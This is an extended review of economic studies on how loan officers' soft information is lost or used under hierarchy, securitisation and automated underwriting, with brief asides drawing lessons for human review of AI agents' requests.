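Lending fell, but delinquencies rose by 30 percent and returns fell by 15 percent. About 5 percent of borrowers normally fell at least 60 days behind within a year, so the increase was roughly one and a half percentage points. If the bank had lent less because it had become choosier, repayment should have improved. Managers who know less about their borrowers would be expected to lend less and choose worse, so the result is evidence of a harm that the Argentine study couldn't find.

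The upgrades had the opposite effect on larger loans. Before an upgrade, the branch had to post these applications to a regional or higher office, and an answer took about two months instead of ten days. Afterwards, the new senior manager could approve more of them at the branch, which then made more of these loans and gathered more information about them. A general decline in the branch can't easily explain these results, because the branch got worse at loans now handled further from the person in charge but better at those now handled closer. Staff may have neglected small loans to concentrate on large ones, although the bank also gave upgraded branches more staff.

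Within the branch, the gains on large loans didn't make up for the losses on small ones. The bank as a whole may still have benefited, because its regional offices had more time for other work. Its profits rose over the period, but Skrastins and Vig do not claim that the upgrades caused the rise.

These results seem to conflict with those from Argentina, where an approver in the same branch gave the officer's grades nearly full weight. In India the new superior was also in the same branch, but small loans still got worse, so working in the same building is evidently not always enough to prevent this. One possible reason for the difference is that an Argentine officer could discuss a $16 million credit line with his superior at length, while no senior manager would spend an hour hearing about a $1,300 loan. Another is that the Indian junior managers made less effort because someone could now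 overrule them. In an earlier version of the study, Skrastins and Vig (2015) reported that hierarchy affected the loans partly through interference by managers.

An extra layer of hierarchy did significantly less harm in states with more corruption. Skrastins and Vig measured corruption using a Transparency International survey of how many people in each state had paid a bribe for banking services, usually to get a loan. Managers with more freedom can act on what they know, but dishonest ones can also approve loans in exchange for bribes. A superior who can overrule them limits that damage but also wastes some of what honest managers have learned.

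### Does writing it down help?

An officer could explain a score of 5 in writing to a senior approver who can't tell what it means. Filomeni and colleagues studied a large European bank that gives officers two ways to add soft information to a borrower's computed rating. Officers fill in a questionnaire with fixed answers, which the bank converts into points. They can also propose an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and support it with detailed notes that a unit at headquarters reviews.

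Officers in branches further from headquarters gave more favourable answers on the questionnaire but were less likely to propose overrides. Filomeni and colleagues think the officers were manipulating the rating system. Nobody adjusted the questionnaire answers later, so inflating them was fairly safe, whereas an override note exposed the officer to inspection. Even though the officer's opinion had been turned into a number, approvers gave borrowers at distant branches less credit than nearby borrowers with the same final rating. They had good reason to do so if distant officers were inflating their answers.

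Distance doesn't always discourage written notes. Filomeni and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and Hauswald at a large American bank, where officers far from headquarters were more likely to write detailed notes if they had real authority over the loan.

In *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues studied the comments that loan officers attached to 550 loan applications, which mid-sized Italian companies made to a large European bank in 2011 and 2012. The approver knew who had written the comments. Cerchiello and colleagues scored each comment by adding a point for every positive word, such as "improve" or "renewed", subtracting one for every negative word, such as "litigation", and dividing the total by the comment's length.

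A loan officer's comment that was one standard deviation more positive was associated with more than three times the odds of approval and about 6 percent more credit. Both effects were smaller the farther the branch was from headquarters. Positive comments also sped up decisions, but less so when they came from distant branches, which suggests that headquarters trusted those comments less. It had some reason to be wary, because part of an officer's pay depended on loan volume.

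Yet the comments predicted default. Firms were roughly 30 percent less likely to default for each standard deviation increase in how positive the comments about them were, and the relationship was stronger for distant branches. So headquarters, on average, gave less weight to comments from the branches whose comments predicted default best. Officers had put some of what they knew into writing, and the loss came when somebody else had to act on it. Cerchiello and colleagues suggest that distant officers were careful about what they wrote because their reputations were at stake. This would also explain why the same distance could go with inflated answers on a questionnaire that nobody inspected.

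Headquarters might not have made better lending decisions by trusting the comments more. Distant approvers did lend more in response to positive comments about customers who also bought other products from the bank, and these firms turned out more likely to default. Approvers also relied more on comments when the loan had collateral, which would reduce the loss from a mistake. The evidence is limited because it comes from one bank and one year, only about 70 of the applications were rejected, and counting words misses much of what a comment means.

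Knowing the loan officer seems to help the approver understand the officer's report. Cerchiello and colleagues cite work by Qian, Strahan and Yang, who found that a bank's internal ratings predicted defaults better when the loan officer and the branch manager had worked together longer. This agrees with the Argentine result on experienced officers, and a better form can't supply the familiarity that comes from working together.

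Better reading tools can recover some of the remaining soft information. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, had ChatGPT interpret and rewrite loan officers' assessments. Adding these texts to ordinary credit data significantly improved predictions of default, and ChatGPT's versions were particularly useful. This use of ChatGPT helps the reader of an assessment the officer has already written, which is different from a borrower using it to get a loan.

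### Loan applications written with ChatGPT

Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, simulated what would happen if borrowers used ChatGPT to write their loan applications. They used 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to one another and borrowers described in their own words why they needed money. Lenders funded 8.4 percent of the requests, and about a third of those loans defaulted.

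Cong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the descriptions clear and compelling and the borrower sound trustworthy. Spelling errors fell by 78 percent. Readers who didn't know which samples had been rewritten rated the new versions 2.3 points higher for writing quality on a ten-point scale and were 1.5 points more willing to lend.

They then built a model of a lender that reads both the text and the borrower's credit data, and measured the soft information in the text as

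soft information = performance with text and credit data − performance with credit data alone

The lender earned a return of 14.4 percent with credit data alone. The table shows its results when it could also read the descriptions. A false approval is a loan that defaulted although the lender expected it to be repaid.

| Text the lender reads | Return | Rate of false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' own words | 23.9% | 6.8% |
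| ChatGPT's version, lender unprepared | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| ChatGPT's version, lender retrained on such text | 20.6% | 12.2% |

The descriptions ChatGPT rewrote were almost worthless to a lender that had learned from the originals, because it still took good writing as a sign of a good borrower and now every description was well written. The descriptions also became more alike, especially among borrowers with good credit, whose writing had varied most. After retraining on ChatGPT's text, the lender relied more on hard data and recovered much of its return, but its rate of false approvals stayed well above the original.

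In the simulation, almost every borrower was more likely to get a loan with ChatGPT than without it, no matter how many others used it, so everyone ended up using it. Lenders then adjusted, and the chance of getting a loan returned to about its original level.

Cong and colleagues attribute the lender's recovery to hard data, but by their own measure the text still seems to have helped. After retraining, the lender earned 6.2 percentage points more with the rewritten text than with credit data alone, compared with 9.5 points more with the original text. On a standard measure of how well a model separates good loans from bad, the rewritten text helped as much as the original. Much of the initial loss therefore looks temporary, because it came from applying a model trained on the original text to the rewritten text. A lender with a current language model might recover more, since the simulation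 used BERT, an early and much weaker one.

The simulation also can't show how real borrowers would behave. ChatGPT had only the old descriptions to work from, but a borrower using it today might answer its questions and add facts they would otherwise have left out. The effect also depends on who benefits most from help with writing. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurs and job applicants, found that AI sometimes made it easier to tell experts from non-experts, particularly among people from countries where English is not the main language. AI helped the experts in this group more, presumably because they had knowledge to convey and had struggled to put it into English.

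### An overseer's written reasons

Applying this to AI oversight is an inference, and how well it applies depends on what the overseer writes. If the software company's engineer notes that the "test" database holds live data, a reviewer in another office can check that, so distance shouldn't matter much. If she writes that the agent's plan looks careless, her note is more like an Argentine officer's grade. A reviewer who has never worked with her can't tell how worried she is, and may rely on the agent's score on automated tests instead.

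The company could check whether it is ignoring useful notes by comparing past notes with what happened later, as Cerchiello and colleagues did with defaults. If requests approved despite a note raising concerns caused more trouble than other approved requests, reviewers are probably ignoring useful information, and asking engineers for longer notes wouldn't fix that. A language model could make this comparison across thousands of notes. The company would still learn little about the requests it refused, because nobody would know what harm they might have done.

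The Prosper simulation points to a further risk if engineers let an AI draft their notes. An engineer who glanced at a request and one who spent an hour on it could submit equally thorough notes, and a reviewer who had learned to trust detailed notes would trust both. Keeping the engineer's own rough words beside the polished version would take little effort and would preserve some evidence of how closely the engineer had looked.

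## What is lost and gained when a model decides alone

Even the most distant approver at the Argentine bank worked for the same lender as the loan officer, and that lender would bear the loss if the borrower defaulted. But in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders sold most of their riskier loans to investors, who never spoke to a loan officer and relied on a few numbers and a statistical model. The model's predictions failed badly, partly because lenders had stopped collecting information that wasn't in those numbers.

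### Selling the loan and the risk

Securitisation means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again, while the investors bear most of the risk of default. In the American subprime market, which serves people with recent credit problems, lenders securitised about 30 percent of new mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006.

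Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that selling loans to investors took away lenders' reason to look closely at borrowers. Investors could see a borrower's credit score, but they couldn't see whether the lender had asked if the borrower's job was safe or noticed that an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. So they paid the same for a loan whether or not the lender had checked.

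As a simplified example, suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and each wants to borrow $100,000. Ninety of them will repay $120,000 and ten will repay nothing. The lender can identify those ten by spending $2,000 to check each applicant. If it keeps its loans, it should check. It would then earn $1.8 million on the good loans and spend $200,000 on checks, for a profit of $1.6 million. If it lent to everyone without checking, it would lose $1 million on the bad loans and its profit would be only $800,000.

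Now suppose the lender sells every loan, and investors trust it to have checked the borrowers. They pay $120,000 per loan, so the lender makes $20,000 on each one, including the bad ones. It earns $2 million if it skips the checks and $1.6 million if it does them. Investors can work this out, so they pay only $108,000, a fair price because it is the average repayment across all 100 borrowers. The lender then earns $800,000, half of what it made with checks at the higher price. It still has no reason to check, because it would lose a sale each time it turned away a bad borrower.

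In this example, the lender must keep at least a third of its loans, with no choice over which ones, before investors can trust it to check borrowers. Rajan and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists in a more detailed model, where the lender also uses soft information to set interest rates. In that model, the lender investigates only borrowers whose hard information is middling, because the decision on the others is already clear enough. Stein's argument is about managers who can't prove to a head office what they know, and this one extends it to lenders who can't prove what they know to a buyer.

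### Interest rates and defaults, 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested this on a database that covered more than 90 percent of securitised subprime loans. For each year, they estimated how well two pieces of hard information explained the interest rates on new loans:

interest rate = a + b₁ × FICO score + b₂ × loan-to-value ratio + error

The FICO score is a widely used American credit score based on a person's borrowing history, not their income or assets. The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the house's value. Together, these two numbers explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. In 1997, lenders often charged very different rates to borrowers with the same score and ratio, but this was much less common by 2006.

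The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, by about 6.8 percent a year for scores below 600 and about 2.5 percent a year for higher scores. We would expect this pattern if lenders were losing soft information, because that information should matter most for borrowers with poor scores.

Defaults became harder to predict as lenders came to rely more on credit scores. More accurate scores would also have led lenders to rely on them more, but they should have made defaults easier to predict. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and how well the borrower had documented their income and assets. The researchers then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It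 predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did.

The table shows by how many percentage points the predictions fell short for the last two years. The second column is for a model refitted each year with all the earlier loans, and the third is for the same model with changes in house prices included.

| Year of loan | Model from 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with house prices |
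|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 on, they were also larger for borrowers who had documented little about their finances. A lender's own enquiries would have mattered most for these borrowers.

A badly built model would have failed in any period, so Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test, which looks for the effect where it should not appear. They used poorly documented loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few of them. They fitted the model to loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on loans from 1999, then fitted it to loans from 1997 through 1999 to predict defaults on loans from 2000. The prediction errors averaged about zero and had no clear relationship with credit scores or loan-to-value ratios.

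Falling house prices are the most obvious rival explanation for the model's error, and they clearly caused many defaults. To account for them, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. About half of the error remained. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were still rising.

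Rajan and colleagues didn't know how many loans each lender sold, so they inferred the effect of loan sales from its timing and from the kinds of borrowers it affected. Another change that loosened lending to the same people in the same years could look similar. They rule out one such change, cheaper funding for lenders. Cheaper funding would have brought in riskier borrowers, but it would also have widened the range of interest rates lenders charged, and that range narrowed.

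It is also unclear how much of the missing information was soft. In the published version, Rajan and colleagues (2015) describe lenders who set rates using only the variables they reported to investors and ignored other information relevant to credit. Some of what they ignored could have been hard information, which a longer reporting form would capture. Rajan and colleagues also found that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitisation spread. Rates had partly reflected lenders' private opinions of borrowers, and investors lost that signal when lenders stopped forming those opinions.

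### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship measured under one set of rules may break down when the rules change, because people respond by behaving differently. For example, a borrower with a credit score of 620 who got a mortgage in 1998 had usually also satisfied a lender that might have to keep the loan. By 2006, a borrower with the same score might have gotten a mortgage without satisfying any lender. The default model rated the two as equally risky because their recorded numbers were the same.

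More historical data doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, as Rajan and colleagues point out, by mixing loans made under different incentives. Refitting the model to recent loans helps only after enough of them have defaulted. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on undocumented loans by about 60 percent in November 2007, after the prices of subprime securities had been falling for months.

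Refitting also can't bring back the lost information. In the example with 100 applicants, a refitted model would correctly predict that ten will default but couldn't identify which ten. The number of defaults would no longer surprise investors, but good borrowers would still pay for the losses on bad ones.

The default model went wrong because people outside it changed their behavior, which its own calculations could not have revealed. This suggests that a reward model fitted to careful human ratings could mislead in the same way if raters later became careless.

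### People and a machine judge the same car loans

The mortgage evidence shows that a model can fail when people stop gathering information. It doesn't show that people make better decisions than a model when both have the same file, and the best experiment on that point favours the model.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. Underwriting means judging an application and setting the loan's terms. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a human underwriter or to the machine. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Most borrowers were high-risk, and they paid interest of about 19 percent.

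The human underwriters' loans earned a 26.4 percent profit on the money invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2 percent. Its borrowers were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8 percent, although it charged them about 0.44 points more interest. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues estimated part of their profit. But the machine's profit advantage was nearly the same (2.5 points) for about 19,000 loans old enough to have run their full term.

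According to Jansen and colleagues, the machine simply put a borrower's risk factors into an equation from an ordinary regression, much like the weighted sum in a basic credit score. The human underwriters used printed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, so a borrower near the bottom of a tier got the same rate as one near the top. Part of the machine's advantage may have come from replacing these tiers with a continuous formula, which the lender could also have given its staff.

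People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The machine did better on loans to borrowers with low credit scores or heavy debts, and on loans whose outcome was hard to predict. This goes against the common belief that difficult cases need human judgment.

The underwriters also had reasons to approve bad loans. Indarte (2021), a finance professor who discussed the study at a conference, noted that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. The lender had to outbid rivals for each loan, and a low interest rate made it more likely to win. Underwriters needed an exception to lend high-risk borrowers more than 125 percent of the car's value, and had to charge them a higher rate. Loans approved by people clustered just below that limit. Among these loans, those approved by the machine were 8 percentage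 points less likely to default within three years than those approved by people.

Jansen and colleagues conclude that people did worse both because of their incentives and because they struggled with complicated files. Indarte questions whether the data can separate these explanations, since complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate. The difference matters to a lender that wants to keep its staff, because it could fix the incentive problem by changing how it pays them.

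Indarte also doubts that the result would carry over to small-business lending, where soft information matters more. In this kind of car lending, the dealer works with the customer and sends the application to several lenders. The underwriter might phone the dealer about something odd in the file but has no relationship with the borrower. The experiment therefore compared two ways of reading a file, and the human underwriters knew little that was not in it.

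An earlier study of a large car lender also found large gains from automated scoring. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimated that it raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from turning away high-risk borrowers, and half from offering larger or more generous loans to safer ones.

### How loan officers misread a file

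The car-loan experiment measured how much worse people did, but it couldn't show how they reasoned. Liu (2020) examined reasoning more closely in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, a study of a large Chinese lender to small businesses. Its loan officers saw a file of personal and accounting data, could look at photographs and make phone calls, and then decided how much to lend. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random, so consistent differences between officers' decisions came from the officers.

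Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the file alone and used it to design a rule that would shift larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay. On loans not used to train the model, the rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 percent. This estimate is calculated from past loans, and no lender has tested it by following the model.

Liu then trained a separate model for each officer to predict that officer's decisions from the file. These models showed that officers used between 25 and 56 variables, although 147 variables strongly predicted repayment. Officers also mostly added up the good and bad points. A weighted sum of the variables they used explained 83 to 92 percent of the variation in their file-based decisions. A weighted sum of the 147 variables explained only 66 percent of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The remaining 34 percent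 came from patterns that a sum can't capture, such as a figure that is a bad sign for one kind of firm but harmless for another.

The officers also overreacted to striking figures. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1 percent had an alarming number somewhere in their accounts, compared with 15.8 percent of those who repaid. Such a number is therefore a real warning, but a weaker one than it seems. If one borrower in ten defaults overall, the risk for a borrower with an alarming number is

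(0.10 × 0.281) / (0.10 × 0.281 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 16.5 percent

About five out of six of these borrowers would still repay. The officers lent them too little, probably because an alarming figure is typical of borrowers who default, and people tend to confuse being typical of defaulters with being likely to default. The fall in the fittings maker's profits could easily count against her in this way.

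Even so, the officers knew things that the file did not contain. Liu measured this as

soft information = officer's decision − decision predicted from the file

An officer's mood could also create a gap between the officer's judgment and what a model of that officer predicts, but mood would not predict repayment, and Liu found that the gap strongly did. Some of the gap might still reflect hard information that the officer combined in a way the model missed.

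The same alarming figures that distorted officers' judgment also led them to gather more soft information. Liu explains this with a simple model of attention. If a firm's cash flow suddenly jumps, an officer can learn a lot about the borrower from one phone call that establishes whether the business has changed or the figure is a fluke. The officer would learn much less from a call about an ordinary figure, so an officer with limited time should call about the strange ones. A lender that replaced its officers with the repayment model would correct their overreaction but lose the information they gather from these calls.

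Liu tried to keep some of the benefit by training the algorithm on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. It then gave more weight to items in the file that correlated with what those officers had learned. Its decisions were better than both the officers' and the original model's. But the lender would still need some officers making calls, because otherwise it would have nothing to train the next version on.

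### A shock the models had not seen

Jansen and colleagues studied a lender in fairly stable times. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after Covid arrived. Lenders usually let software decide the clear cases and send the rest to a credit analyst, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the method with differences between borrowers. But at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at certain credit scores, and borrowers just above and just below those scores were otherwise similar.

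Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between the two methods before the pandemic. This fits the earlier experiment, in which people matched the machine on loans to borrowers with fairly good credit, as these borrowers had. After the pandemic began, automated loans became more likely to default than loans approved by analysts. Khoei estimates the difference at 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

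These estimates seem too large to hold for automated loans in general, since only 2.7 percent of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. They apply to borrowers whose method of approval depended on which side of a cutoff they fell. With Khoei's full set of controls, crossing a cutoff changed the method for only about one loan in twelve, so the calculation turns a small jump in defaults into a large effect and would magnify a small error in the same way. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. Khoei also found that lenders who automated everything did worse after the shock than lenders who used both methods, especially with poorer and riskier borrowers, but the two groups of lenders also differed in other ways.

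The analysts seem to have reacted to the news. They approved smaller and shorter loans, and Khoei suggests that they allowed for coming layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. They may also have discounted credit scores that looked too good because borrowers could postpone payments. All of this relied on public knowledge that nobody had yet built into the models, not on knowing the borrower. A lender that updated its model faster, or fed it current news, might have avoided some of the losses.

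Lenders can also respond to a shock by switching their models off. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) examines an online platform for small-business loans in March 2020. Demand for loans doubled from its pre-pandemic level, but most lenders cut back sharply or stopped lending within the month. Their models had learned from conditions that no longer existed. An earlier draft, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2022), also attributes the cutbacks to the lenders' own funding, which they lost at the same time. Losing funding would have stopped a relationship lender too.

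### What happened to long relationships in Italy

Most banks that adopt AI keep their loan officers and long-standing customers. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) studied how AI and relationship lending work together in Italy. From a Bank of Italy survey, they identified the banks that used AI and large datasets to judge borrowers, which were 9 out of 124 at the start of 2019 and 14 by the end of 2020. Because firms' need for cash changed so much during the pandemic, they took firms that borrowed from at least two banks and compared what each firm got from its different banks in the same quarter.

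In 2019, firms with longer relationships with banks that didn't use AI got less new credit from them and paid higher interest. Economists call this rent extraction. A bank that knows a firm well can overcharge it, because rival banks can't tell whether the firm is sound and so hesitate to make a better offer. In 2020 the pattern reversed. Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that the effect of a long relationship improved for firms by about 1.4 percent on lending and 0.09 percentage points on the interest rate. The relationship worked a bit like insurance, in that the firm paid extra in good years and got help in a bad one.

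Banks with AI treated their long-standing customers much the same in both years. In 2019 they offered these customers better terms than other banks offered theirs, and in 2020 the terms were not significantly different. So these customers avoided most of the insurance premium and, as far as the data can show, were no worse off than other banks' customers when the crisis came.

A second comparison looks less favourable to AI. Firms with longer relationships had about 5 percent more in term loans during the crisis, but only about 2 percent more if a bank with AI provided half of their credit. The effects on investment and wages were much smaller. A smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome, because customers of banks with AI started with better terms.

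It is also uncertain how far these results concern soft information. Gambacorta and colleagues measured a relationship by its length, which reflects both what the bank has learned and any unspoken promise to help in hard times. If a bank using AI starts to set terms from a firm's current figures, that promise might weaken even if the bank knows as much as before. The fittings maker's loan officer, for example, could know exactly why profits fell and still be unable to help her in return for nine years of loyalty.

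### Borrowers whom no officer would have met

Lending based on local relationships doesn't help firms that lack them. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), which uses confidential survey data from the US Census Bureau, reports that the share of American banks using AI rose from 14 percent in 2017 to 43 percent in 2019. Banks that used more AI lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they had less soft information. Their distant borrowers also defaulted less and paid lower interest rates than the distant borrowers of banks that used less AI. The increase in distant lending was larger in poorer areas and in places with few banks.

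Well-run banks might both adopt AI and lend well at a distance, so the study also used each bank's proximity to companies that sell AI. Being near a vendor should make a bank more likely to buy AI without directly affecting how it treats distant borrowers. The result held when the study used this measure, but the assumption could be wrong, since AI vendors may cluster in cities where banks are more capable in other ways. Cloud computing and other software had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects some banks being good with technology.

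Without a model, many of these firms would probably have dealt with a lender who knew almost nothing about them, or perhaps received no loan at all. They did not have the option of an officer who had known them for nine years. Automation can lose little soft information about such borrowers, because nobody was going to gather it.

### Which loans gain and which lose

The studies disagree most sharply about risky borrowers. In mortgages, the model failed worst for people with low credit scores. In car loans, the machine's advantage was greatest for people with low credit scores. Both can be true, because the effect of replacing a person with a model has two parts:

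gain from automating = (model's result from the file − person's result from the file) − what the person adds from outside the file

Risky borrowers' files are harder to read, which favours the model, but there is also more to find out about these borrowers beyond the file, which favours a person who looks. The car underwriters had little chance to look and some reason not to, so the model's advantage in reading files decided the result. Mortgage lenders once had both the chance and a reason to look, and investors had fitted their models to loans from those years. Officers at the Chinese lender added something from phone calls, but they lost more by misreading the file.

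The same formula suggests that a bank can lose the benefit of soft information before it automates anything. If senior approvers already ignore what the loan officer knows, as they seem to have done at the higher levels of the Argentine bank, the bank loses very little by replacing those approvers with a model. It would lose much more by automating decisions that loan officers make themselves.

The clearest candidates for automation are therefore standardised consumer loans, loans to distant firms and loans too small to justify a visit. Lenders make many of them, so a model has plenty of outcomes to learn from. Automation could do the most harm to decisions about loans to firms with thin records and long local histories. The same is true of any type of loan made just after conditions have changed, until somebody updates the model.

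The formula assumes that the same details in a file will indicate the same risk after the switch as before, an assumption that failed in mortgage lending. A trial like the car lender's can't fully test this, because people still decided half of the applications while it ran. If the formula decided all of them, dealers might learn which details help an application and adjust what they submit, and the formula would then be used on applications unlike those it was fitted to. A lender could watch for this by continuing to send a small random share of applications to people and comparing defaults between the two groups.

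There is little evidence on loans like the fittings maker's, because none of these studies compared a model with an officer who had known the borrower for nine years. The car underwriters never met their borrowers, the Chinese officers knew theirs mainly through phone calls, and the Italian banks that used AI kept their staff.

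## What loan officers add when they can overrule a machine

At many lenders, a model makes a recommendation and a loan officer can overrule it. The car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues gave each application either to a person or to a machine, so it can't show what an officer adds after seeing the machine's recommendation.

### A lender that brought its officers back

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Until 2020 its loan officers made the lending decisions, and from 2021 to mid-2023 an AI model made all of them. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say. It did so partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so the model could no longer offset high risk with higher rates. Competition was also pushing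 the company to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

The AI first recommends approval or refusal, using more than 20,000 variables, including data from the national credit registry and records of what applicants buy. It also proposes a credit limit, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who helped prepare the application. The loan officer makes the decision and has to write down the reasons for it.

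Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI. Their average credit limit was about 162,000 yuan (roughly $22,000), compared with the AI's 127,000. They charged 14.5 percent interest and allowed 25 months, compared with the AI's 18.2 percent and 17 months. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans they approved. According to the company, officers rarely refused an application that the AI had approved, so they used their discretion mostly to lend more.

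### How much the officers earned

To measure what an officer added, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms:

officer's contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan at the AI's higher rate. On that assumption, the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount lent.

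But each yuan would have earned more on the AI's terms (7.0 percent, compared with 5.9). If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on those terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, and the officer's decision would have cost it money. The same problem affects the overall results, because officers set limits 27 percent higher than the AI did but average profit was only 9 percent higher. How far an officer raised the limit explains about 37 percent of the variation in measured contributions, much more than any other change the officer made to the terms.

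On average, officers added profit equal to 0.2 percent of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on 43 percent of loans. This average depends partly on Chen and colleagues' assumption that, when the AI refused an application, the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average interest rate. That rate is generally lower than the rates the AI proposed, so the assumption reduces the AI's estimated profit and makes the officers look better. The average is so close to zero that a different assumption could make it negative.

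Officers' contributions varied widely between loans, which the averages don't show. The middle half ranged from a loss of 1.8 percent to a gain of 3.6 percent, and the worst losses exceeded 20 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on when officers help and when they do harm.

### What officers wrote, and when they did worse

The officers' written reasons gave Chen and colleagues an unusually direct view of soft information. Three research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. The topics were the prospects of the business, support from the borrower's family, and explanations of a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether an existing client or an acquaintance had recommended the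 borrower, and whether the comment was among the longest 25%.

The researchers used three signs of a possible conflict of interest. The first was that the officer and the borrower came from the same province. The second was that the customer officer worked in a remote area where loan officers seldom came to check on them. The third was that the loan officer had approved fewer loans than usual that day, which was embarrassing because a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress.

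The last group of measures concerns errors of judgment. Some are signs of tiredness, such as whether a loan was approved in the busiest hours or next to a public holiday. Others are meant to measure algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it does better. One officer told the researchers that people with ten years' experience had better judgment than the model.

The table shows how each measure was related to the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns split the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it judged its officers.

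| Measure | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Borrower recommended | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Same home province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
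| Remote customer officer | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower owes other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Next to a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Every sign of soft information was associated with better results for the officer, and every sign of a conflict of interest or poor judgment with worse ones. Results were worse when the officer and borrower shared a home province. An officer might know more about people from home, but if so, favouritism seems to have outweighed that benefit.

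Even so, these twelve measures, together with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, account for only about 3 percent of the variation in officers' contributions across decisions.

The largest difference in the table is for borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues reason that such cases are complicated and suit the AI, so an officer who keeps changing its terms must be averse to it. Officers did do worse on these loans, but the data don't show why. An officer could trust the model in general and still misjudge how much more debt a business can carry.

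### Judging officers on repayment

In the first half of 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating loan officers, who may have focused on approving as many loans as possible. From 1 July, it evaluated them by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous twelve months.

Soft information then became more valuable. The gain associated with family support almost quadrupled, and comments about business prospects, which had made no difference before, were now associated with better results. The losses on borrowers from the officer's own province and on applications from remote areas shrank and were no longer statistically significant. This fits Stein's argument that people work harder to gather information when they can gain from it.

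But the losses linked to poor judgment grew. Officers did even worse on borrowers with other debts, and loans approved in the busiest hours, which had been no worse than others, now earned noticeably less. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were held responsible for defaults trusted the AI less and found the work more tiring. So paying people for good outcomes can encourage them to investigate more, but also to overrule a model that is more accurate than they are.

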